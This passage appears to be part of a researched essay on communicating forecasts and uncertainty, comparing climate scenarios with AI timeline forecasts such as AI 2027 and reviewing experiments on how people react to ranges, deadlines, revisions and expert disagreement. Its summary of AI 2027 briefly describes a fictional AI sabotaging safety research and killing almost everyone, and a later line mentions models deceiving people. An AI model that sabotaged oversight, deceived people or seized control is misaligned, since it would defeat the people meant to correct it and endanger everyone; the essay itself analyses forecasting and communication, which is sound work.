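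Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what people choose to do. They thought the kind of probabilities used in the natural sciences did not fit such choices and would suggest knowledge that nobody had. Assigning probabilities is also difficult because a scenario becomes less likely if it alarms governments into cutting emissions.

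Schneider's fear largely came true with a later scenario, RCP8.5. It is one of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011, and is named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It assumed very high emissions, and its developers gave it no probability. Many researchers and journalists nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect without new climate policies. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. It led to almost 5°C of warming, compared with about 3°C under the policies of the time. They wanted scenario developers to say how likely each pathway was.

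Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year because total emissions since 2005 had followed it closely. Both sides could be right, since a pathway can match 15 years of emissions and still be a poor guide to 2100. A probability assigned to RCP8.5 in 2011 might also have been wrong, because few experts then foresaw how cheap solar power would become.

Theodore Shepherd and colleagues argued in 2018 for describing climate risk through storylines without probabilities. Each storyline describes a physically consistent chain of events, with an emphasis on what drives it. A water manager could start from an empty reservoir and work back to the combination of warming and shifting storms that would cause it. This avoids false precision and suits people who think about risk in terms of events. But to decide whether to spend her budget on the reservoir or a flood wall, the manager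 still needs some idea of which failure is more likely.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), drew similar complaints. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research. China steals one of its models, and around the end of 2027 OpenBrain's AI far surpasses people. Staff find signs that the system is sabotaging safety research. In the "race" ending, the company presses on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

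*AI 2027* describes its story on the opening page as its authors' "best guess" and "one of many possible futures", and gives predictive accuracy as their goal. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo predicts AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

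They could hold all these views because 2027 was their mode, the year they thought most likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but she thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving later, and her median is after 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explained in a footnote that its scenario showed something like the authors' mode, but its opening page had no similar note until November 2025.

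Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the thinking behind it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The group wanted a story "as plausible as possible" at that level of detail, and accepted that many details would be unlikely. For instance, the scenario gives the AI specific goals that Lifland recalled considering perhaps 10% or 20% likely. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, as happens in the "race" ending, below 50%.

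Lifland explained why the writers couldn't simply choose the most likely event at each point. If some startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once over three years. A story made only of likely months would therefore be too uneventful.

Stories are also harder to revise than numbers. Kokotajlo's median had moved a year later by the time of publication, but the team kept the scenario's dates, partly because changing them would have meant a lot of rewriting.

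Many readers treated the story as a prediction. Lifland thinks the title contributed to this, and says some people fixated on 2027 or were annoyed to learn it was not the authors' median. Semafor called the scenario a "gloomy prediction" and described only the ending in which humanity dies. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had implied it was confident about 2027. Some had also compared its old mode with its new median, which made its change of mind look larger than it was. Press coverage and an author's impressions can't show how many ordinary readers made these mistakes.

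Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, accepts in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that society is unprepared for superhuman AI, but calls the scenario "a work of fiction". He thinks it persuades through its thriller style and offers no serious analysis of alternatives. He also tries to estimate the probability of the darker ending. He supposes it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, and gets about 4 in 100 billion.

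Marcus is right that the whole story is much less likely than its parts, but his number depends almost entirely on the 5% he assigns to each development. With 70% for each, the result is 6%, and with 90% it is 43%. The developments are also unlikely to be independent, since a company that has automated its programming has a better chance of automating its research. His figure also covers only one path to an AI takeover, so it doesn't give the overall chance of a takeover.

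He adds that such stories backfire by making superintelligence seem inevitable, which helps AI companies raise money. He offers no evidence about what readers concluded. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* is more relaxed and recommends the text both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction.

### Catastrophe without opposition

Other scenarios describe a slow loss of control. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's version, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues imagine people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI takes over their roles. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the danger worse and none that slows it. As examples of opposition,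 Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries.

He would replace the single trajectory with branching paths. In some, people form movements against AI. In others, people whose livelihoods depend on AI defend it, or countries diverge because their institutions differ. People might even react so strongly to the expectation of superhuman AI that they prevent it, making the prediction false. Climate forecasters face the same difficulty with emissions.

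Jedlička's objection matters most for scenarios that depend on resistance failing. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain a revolt, and the probability of that step should be multiplied with those of the other steps. Jedlička calls the gradual scenarios unlikely without estimating how unlikely, and he acknowledges that he has not turned his list of social mechanisms into a procedure for writing better scenarios.

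### Writing oneself into a scenario

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more personal kind of scenario in two experiments. Participants answered questions about their lives, and an AI system used the answers to write the opening of a story about them. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggested a few words whenever they paused.

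In the first experiment, with 1,007 adults, the co-writing group imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 adults, the co-writing group imagined a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story related to the subject, and the other used the same AI system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

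| Effect of co-writing (standard deviations) | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both risks feel closer but changed attitudes substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. They also used different attitude questions in the second experiment, though they found little sign that other differences explain the gap.

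The topics did not include AI policy. If settled opinions do limit the effect, a story about an AI catastrophe would probably change fewer minds now than it would have before the warnings of September 2026.

Specific details helped some participants and put others off. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme in comments on what worked and also in comments on what didn't. One participant in the satellite experiment found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others focused so much on their own predicament that they overlooked the policy. But in 23% of the positive comments about the satellite story, participants described rehearsing what they would do, which might increase self-efficacy.

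The questions about closeness asked whether people could imagine the effects and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives, but not how likely the event was. Carroll's results suggest that writing a story would also make the event seem more likely, even though a participant's own story contains no new evidence that it will happen. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to make an invented risk feel personal. They measured everything right after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effects last.

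### One scenario or several

A second scenario can reduce the bias that the first creates. In three experiments by Hirt and Markman, people explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes before judging what was likely. Explaining two reduced the bias towards the outcome people had explained, even when the second was not the opposite of the first. It also led people to think of further possibilities on their own. But the second outcome had to seem plausible, so a token alternative would probably not help much.

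Lifland says the team added a second ending to *AI 2027* partly so that readers would not overestimate the team's confidence. But both endings share the same events up to late 2027, so they offer no alternative date for AGI's arrival, which may be one reason readers fixated on the year. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the entries.

CFG, a European think tank, contrasts single stories with sets that have several branches, such as Shell's energy scenarios. Readers can also mistake one scenario in a set for the forecast. When there are three, people tend to choose the middle one, which is why the IPCC built its 2000 scenarios around four storylines. RCP8.5 also belonged to a set of four, but people still treated it as the expected future.

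A label does not always determine how people read a scenario. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, but a reader who sees only the title could mistake the year for a forecast.

Probabilities are more useful for groups of scenarios than for single stories. Any exact sequence of events in *AI 2027* has a tiny chance of happening, and publishing that number would mostly encourage readers to stop reading. Forecasters can estimate the chance that AI automates its own research before 2030, which could happen in thousands of possible stories, and later check whether it did.

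## When it might happen: timelines, deadlines and revised forecasts

A passenger is waiting for a bus, and there is a 20% chance that the company has cancelled it. If it is running, it has a 50% chance of arriving by ten past nine, so the overall chance that it arrives by then is 80% of 50%, or 40%. A friend who tells her that it "should be here by ten past" gives her an arrival time that assumes the bus is running and leaves out the chance that it was cancelled.

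AGI forecasts are easy to misread when their dates assume that AGI will arrive. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the panel's quartiles for the date are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying the 25%, 50% and 75% chances for those dates by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives this century | Overall chance |
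|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so AGI is as likely as not to arrive by about 2057, seven years after the conditional median. If an expert gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving this century, her overall chance would stay below 50% until at least 2100, even if her conditional median were 2032.

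People often omit the condition when they summarise a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute states it in full in its text, but its heading gives only "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

Multiplying the medians gives an approximate answer, because the two medians may come from different experts. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, 100% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. Multiplying each expert's own two figures instead gives 8%, 50% and 45%, which have a median of 45%. If the experts who were surest of AGI had also expected it soonest, both methods would have given 40%.

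Researchers can ask the public both questions too. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes in 2024 whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people, and then asked those who said yes when. Only 28.4% said yes, and most of them expected it to take more than 20 years. The reported timelines include "never" as an answer. Without it, they would have presented the dates given by just over a quarter of the sample as the public's view. The yes-or-no question also doesn't record how unsure people are, since someone who sees a 40% chance would have to answer no.

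### "When, not if"

A forecaster can estimate how capable AI will be by a given date, or when it will reach a given level of capability. LEAP's forecast of 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 is of the first kind. LEAP also asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks with the same 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

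Climate scientists can make the same switch, from saying that the world will warm by 1.6°C to 2.4°C by 2065 to saying that it will have warmed by 2°C at some point between 2054 and 2083. In *When, not if*, Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015) showed people one kind of projection or the other for temperature, sea level, ocean acidification and Arctic sea ice. People who read about an uncertain date thought the threat was more serious and were more likely to support action. A plausible reason is that a hopeful reader can settle on the low end of a temperature range, while a range of dates only lets her hope for a delay.

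The result did not hold up in two attempts to repeat it, which Ballard and Lewandowsky themselves joined. Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues describe these attempts in *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?* (2019). They point out that the original experiment had no control group, and that people who saw a range of outcomes had read an introduction of about 270 words, while people who saw a range of dates had read about 120.

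Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues' first new experiment, on 513 American adults, found no reliable difference in how certain or concerned people were when a forecast's date was uncertain rather than its outcome, even among those who had read most attentively. In the second, 214 people read about five invented diseases. They might read that 12 in 100 adults in Africa would have "Laerosis" at some point between 2025 and 2030, or that between 9 and 14 in 100 would have it by 2027. Average concern was 5.78 out of 9 with uncertain dates and 5.73 with uncertain outcomes. The data were about 11 times as probable if the format made no difference as if it did. Small pilot studies had favoured the uncertain-date format, "when, not if", but the researchers now attribute that to chance. They add that this format does no harm, so communicators can use it where it suits them.

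The phrase "when, not if" rarely suits AGI. Climate scientists can use it about 2°C of warming only if they are confident that the world will reach that level. LEAP's experts left a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century, so "AGI is coming, and the only question is when" would misreport their view.

### One warning with three dates

If people ignore AI because it seems far off, an earlier date should worry them more. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group read a different arrival date, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read nothing about timelines. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs,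 and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

Taken together, the three warnings slightly raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, money for retraining or limits on automation. Earlier dates did not generally cause more concern than later ones.

Oddly, only the people who read "2060" were significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news release from Menon's university, UC Merced. A caption in the release says that a shorter timeline worried workers slightly more, which doesn't fit the published abstract.

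Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't measure credibility. A significant result in only one group also doesn't show that the groups differ. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. All three dates may therefore have raised worry by a similar small amount, with only the 2060 group's increase reaching statistical significance.

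If readers were unmoved because they didn't find the claim credible, it would be unfair to call them all dismissive. Someone who doubted in March 2024 that AI would be replacing teachers and nurses by 2026 had weighed the claim and found it unlikely. But a reader who rejects the date may also reject the rest of the warning, which doesn't depend on the date.

Menon and Zhang gave each group a single year, with no range and no probability, so their experiment doesn't show how people react to a range such as "2039 to 2065". A range might be more believable because it includes a date that each reader finds plausible. It might also let readers choose the date that requires the least of them. The experiment was about jobs, and people may react differently to a date for a catastrophe.

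A date of 2030 would probably seem more credible now than it did in early 2024. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within five years half of entry-level office jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10–20%. But a new control group would already have heard such dates in the news, so a repeat of the experiment might find smaller differences between groups even if timelines had come to matter more.

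### When a forecast becomes a deadline

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that to keep warming to about 1.5°C, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by roughly 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. CNN's headline was that the planet had "only until 2030 to stem catastrophic climate change", which presented a milestone on an emissions path as a final deadline.

*In Search of Manifestations and Imaginations of the Climate Crisis* quotes an online diarist who wrote three weeks later that the shock of that headline had not worn off and that the future seemed much less certain. One diary can't show how most readers reacted, but it records the kind of distress that could lead to paralysis. *‘Will polar bears melt?’*, a study of children's questions about climate change, found that some of the questions that mentioned a timeframe were fatalistic. One child asked, "How long before global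 warming kills us all?" The child took the outcome to be a matter of "when, not if."

Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019 that such deadlines are dangerous and that the IPCC should openly challenge them. Each fraction of a degree of warming does more harm, both before and after 2030. An approaching deadline can make desperate measures look reasonable. Once it has passed, people may conclude that it is too late to act or that the scientists were exaggerating.

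A definite limit can help people cooperate, though. In laboratory games that simulate climate negotiations, players pay into a common fund to stop the group from crossing a threshold that would cost everyone heavily. Groups that know where the threshold is usually stay on the safe side, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. When the threshold is uncertain, cooperation collapses, although players still contribute more than they do when there is no threshold.

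Those players benefited from a real limit. Nobody knows where the equivalent limit lies for AI, and a communicator who invented one would lose the benefit as soon as people found out. A government can create a real deadline by requiring companies to meet a safety standard by a certain date, but a forecast that AGI will probably arrive in 2027 doesn't oblige anyone to act by then.

Journalists have blurred this distinction. In January 2026, the forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved to later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo had only changed his estimate, but TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called it a deadline. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) made the forecast of slower progress sound like a reprieve. The Irish Examiner described the expert as delaying a "timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", which implied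 that he controlled the schedule.

The Irish Examiner's story was also mainly about when AI would be able to write code on its own, which is a long way from the destruction of humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six different things that a timeline might measure:

1. the development of an AI system with particular abilities;
2. an effect on the physical world;
3. the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome;
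4. AI research that runs without people;
5. a visible takeover by AI;
6. everyone's death.

Any of these could happen years before the next, or the next might never happen.

### Missed dates and false alarms

A warning can be correct even if nothing happens. Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000 a night and ice on untreated roads costs $5,000. If the chance of ice is 25% each night, doing nothing costs $1,250 a night on average. The town should salt the roads every night, although it will turn out to have been unnecessary on about three nights in four.

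People can lose patience with advice that produces false alarms. In 2015 the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using temperature forecasts and advice from a computer. Volunteers who had seen many false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions. Lowering the rate of false alarms slightly did not help much, but adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions. Volunteers who saw the probability could tell that a night without freezing didn't mean the advice was bad.

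Taylor and colleagues surveyed 50 representatives of European organisations interested in climate forecasts. Just over half of those who answered said they would accept more false alarms about extreme weather in exchange for advance notice of more real events. Those who felt they needed to know "what will happen not what might happen" were keener on information that gave a simple yes or no. These organisations already used forecasts or wanted to, so they were probably more tolerant of false alarms than the public.

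The problem is worse for AGI dates than for weather warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn's volunteers saw forecasts for many nights and could learn how far to trust the probabilities, whereas the public hears a few memorable AI dates and waits years for each. If a forecaster calls 2027 the most likely year but gives it a 20% chance, then by that estimate people who remember only "2027" have an 80% chance of remembering a false alarm.

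A forecast date can also pass uneventfully because people heeded the warning. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts assumed companies would develop AI as fast as was technically feasible. If companies agreed to slow down and 2027 passed uneventfully, the forecast would look like a false alarm to anyone who had missed that assumption.

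Forecasters can limit the damage of a missed forecast by publishing predictions that people can check along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened, and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they put it at about 75%, and in August at 70–90%. Saying that progress ran at two-thirds of the predicted speed is much more informative than saying that the forecast was wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly defines what Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" would mean in practice and describes what would have to happen first. The post calls the prediction unlikely to come true but gives the company some credit for making it.

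Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so it is wrong to treat AI dates as a string of false alarms. Company leaders were the exception, but Todd estimates that a reader would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

### Reading a revision

Hohle and Teigen found in 2015 that people who knew how a forecast had changed expected later forecasts to keep moving in the same direction. People also thought an event more likely if its probability had risen to a given figure than if it had fallen to it. Hohle and Teigen's work on "more than" and "less than" showed that wording can also suggest a trend.

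A careful forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable. If she puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% and expects to say 40% next month, she has reason to say 40% today. Her median date is a partial exception, because it tends to move later as time passes without AGI. If she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2027 to 2036, her median is the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI, nine years remain, and her median moves to the middle of 2032 although she has learned nothing else.

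*AI 2027* is part of a long series of revised forecasts. The table shows the median dates of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, taken from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the group's August and November posts. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. An "automated coder" is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

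| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
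| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date slipped every time in the first five rows, and a reader who saw only those might have expected it to keep slipping. Newspapers in January reported the change as a retreat. His median had moved by about two and a half years since the scenario came out, but some newspapers measured from his old mode, which made the change look larger. Several also credited him with dates from the group's website that were based on Lifland's slower assumptions.

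Then the forecasts reversed direction. The November change was larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In August, Lifland had given a 50% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

Most of that change came from METR's study of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his view: a superhuman AI researcher may arrive next year", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the figures. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. It also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration,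 but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence.

Eighty per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues took from the study. Even under their most aggressive forecast in August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They concluded that their model had been wrong but couldn't establish why. It is therefore reasonable to doubt the new forecast too, but part of the case for trusting it more than the old one is that they also tried several simpler methods, which put the date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

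The coverage again misreported the size of the change. The summary of 凤凰网's article says the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved forward by five months. But as the article itself explains, five months is how far AI's contribution to research speed is ahead of the story in *AI 2027*.

Mowshowitz thinks the November revisions went in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He argues that most of the evidence was available months earlier, so the sudden change was partly people catching up. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events won't happen by the end of 2027, and also bad if it fails when they don't.

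The August forecast included ranges that would have prepared readers for November. Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Someone who had seen only the median would think he had reversed himself, but in August he had already thought an automated coder could arrive in 2027 or take more than 40 years.

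## Admitting ignorance and disagreement

Lifland could put numbers on his doubt about when an automated coder would arrive. Experts can't always do that with what they don't know about AI, and on some questions they contradict one another. Research on "uncertainty" often lumps together three quite different admissions:

- A quantified error, such as the interval around METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.
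- A gap that nobody can quantify, such as how often a future model would start to deceive people outside a laboratory.
- A conflict between experts, such as the sceptics' 0.1% and the worried group's 25% for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

Deep uncertainty consists of ignorance and disagreement. It doesn't include quantified error, because nobody can calculate an honest margin of error without an accepted model. So the evidence that official sources lose little trust when they give a numerical range doesn't apply to most of what an AI expert has to admit.

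### Which admissions cost the most

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. In each, some people read a scientific claim with an admission of uncertainty, and others read the claim without it. Gustafson and Rice call an effect positive if the admission made people more inclined to believe the claim, find it credible or follow its advice, and negative if it made them less inclined.

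| What the message admitted | Publications with a positive effect | Publications with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| A range, probability or margin of error | 7 | 0 |
| A known gap in knowledge | 6 | 7 |
| That later research may change the picture | 2 | 1 |
| Disagreement among experts or studies | 0 | 17 |

A publication can count more than once, and publications that found no effect don't count. Nobody can quantify known gaps or possible future revisions, and the evidence on them is mixed.

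The zeros are not quite accurate, because Gustafson and Rice's own list of studies includes an exception to each. In a 1995 experiment by Johnson and Slovic, giving a range raised trust but made the source seem less expert. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, reporting disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge.

Seven of the 17 negative results are also less damaging than they sound, because the only main effect was that people thought the scientists less certain or felt less certain themselves. Someone who reads that experts disagree and concludes that the experts are unsure has understood the message. The other ten include real losses, such as lower credibility or less willingness to be vaccinated.

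Gustafson and Rice suggest that disagreement does more harm because it is the only admission that gives people direct evidence against the claim. "We don't know how fast the ice will melt" is compatible with any forecast of sea level, but "half of us think this forecast is wrong" counts against the forecast. The harm also depends on the subject. In their 2019 experiment with 2,214 people, disagreement did some damage to a message about climate change but none to messages about genetically modified food or dangerous machinery. The other three admissions had no significant effect on any of the messages.

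Most of these experiments compared different wordings on different subjects, so something other than disagreement might explain part of the pattern. Benjamin and Budescu kept the numbers the same. They showed 130 students pairs of forecasts of how far the sea would rise in southern California over 50 years. In one pair, both experts forecast a rise of 10 to 40 inches. In another, one forecast 10 inches and the other 40.

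The students' best guesses were almost the same, at 25.9 inches when the experts agreed on the range and 25.1 when they conflicted. But the students were more confident in their guesses when the experts agreed (4.28 on a seven-point scale, against 3.78), and they offered to pay less for insurance against being wrong. They also rated the pair that agreed better on seven of eight qualities, including credibility and completeness. A second study with 937 people found the same preference, though the confidence ratings were closer (4.39 against 4.23).

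The second study also varied how much two experts' ranges overlapped. People rated overlapping ranges about as highly as full agreement, and ranges that only touched or lay apart about as poorly as two contradictory figures. If experts on AI timelines published their full ranges, those ranges would probably overlap a good deal, but single figures for the risk of catastrophe, such as 0.1% and 25%, can't overlap.

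Readers also form their own explanations for why experts disagree. Benjamin and Budescu cite research in which people who knew less about a subject, or were less comfortable with numbers, tended to blame the disagreement on incompetence, while people who knew more blamed bias and conflicts of interest. Readers of AI forecasts have reason to suspect bias, since some of the best-known forecasters run AI companies and others campaign for a pause.

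### A range with an open top

Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and three colleagues tested what happens when scientists give a range and then add that they can't quantify everything. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,174 American adults, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Some read that the oceans would rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, or both that and a best case of 1 foot.

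In *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, Giesbrecht reports that half of the participants then read a warning that fiercer storms would push the sea as high as 20 feet along hundreds of miles of coast. They also read that these surges could worsen the effects of sea-level rise in unpredictable ways.

Giving the full range, from 1 to 7 feet, raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the single figure. Giving only the worst case did not raise trust. When the storm passage followed the full range, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than with the single figure. The storm passage did not change trust among people who had read only the single figure or the worst case.

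The evidence shows only that the gain disappeared with the combined message, though others have described this as a backfire. Gustafson and Rice record that message as having no significant effect. If equal numbers read each of the six messages, about 195 people read each one, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of eight to ten points.

The storm passage is also an imperfect test of admitting ignorance, because it introduced a new danger as well as a new doubt. It mentioned a surge of 20 feet to people who had just read that the sea could rise by "as much as 7 feet". The two figures measure different things, but a quick reader could think that the scientists had contradicted themselves. That would also explain why the passage did no harm after the single figure, which gave no upper limit.

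In its sixth assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC had to project sea-level rise even though scientists could not give probabilities for some poorly understood ways in which the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland might break up. For very high emissions, the report gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, which means at least a 66% chance that the true figure lies inside it. It also warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. The report labelled those figures "low confidence" and showed them on the summary chart as a dashed line above the shaded ranges.

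The dashed line is a compromise between the two halves of Howe's experiment. It shows the size of the worst outcome but not its probability. Her experiment didn't test anything like it, so her results can't show whether it reduces trust. Readers can at least see that the scientists considered an outcome beyond the range, which makes a later surprise less likely to look like a mistake.

Readers of a report may not use such an admission. Rutgers' *Assessment of How Climate Scientists Communicate Risk Shows Imperfections, Improvements* describes a review of how climate assessments from 1990 to 2021 presented sea-level rise. The reviewers thought the presentation had improved but "unquantifiable" uncertainty was still the hardest part to communicate. *Lost in Projection*, which examined how planners used such information, found that 54% of climate risk assessments called sea-level rise deeply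 uncertain, but only 8.3% of decisions took this into account, and 71% relied on a single projection. The planners may have ignored the admission because they didn't understand it, or because they had to settle on one figure, such as the height of a sea wall.

### Vaccines and the cost of a correction

Gustafson and Rice left out experiments in which people read several messages in sequence, so their review can't show what happens when a claim later turns out to be wrong. Researchers studied this during the pandemic, when health authorities had to recommend vaccines before knowing exactly how well the vaccines worked.

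Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues studied the immediate downsides of candour. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes their preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Some people read frank descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine's drawbacks, such as being less safe or effective than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurance, for example that its side effects were "acceptable".

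Petersen's team found that candour about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns note in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* that vague reassurance left people barely more willing to be vaccinated than candour did. But Petersen's team tested candour about known drawbacks, and a known drawback is a good reason to want a vaccine less. Their results are better evidence about honesty in general than about admitting ignorance.

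*Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* summarises the 2020 results of political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who studied uncertainty about pandemic models. Scientists who played down the uncertainty gained immediate trust and support for their policies, but risked losing trust later if their projections proved wrong. Stedtnitz and colleagues add that people in the same research reacted badly to news that a death toll was worse than earlier estimates. The experiment didn't test whether they would have reacted better if the first estimate had included a range.

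Two British experiments tested this. For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, that there was a very good chance it would work for them, and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

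The admission initially made almost no difference to trust in the representative or willingness to be vaccinated (*d* = 0.01 for both). After the correction, both fell in both groups, but further among people who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34 for each). The cautious group ended with clearly more trust. They were also slightly more willing to be vaccinated, though that final difference (*d* = 0.20) was not statistically significant.

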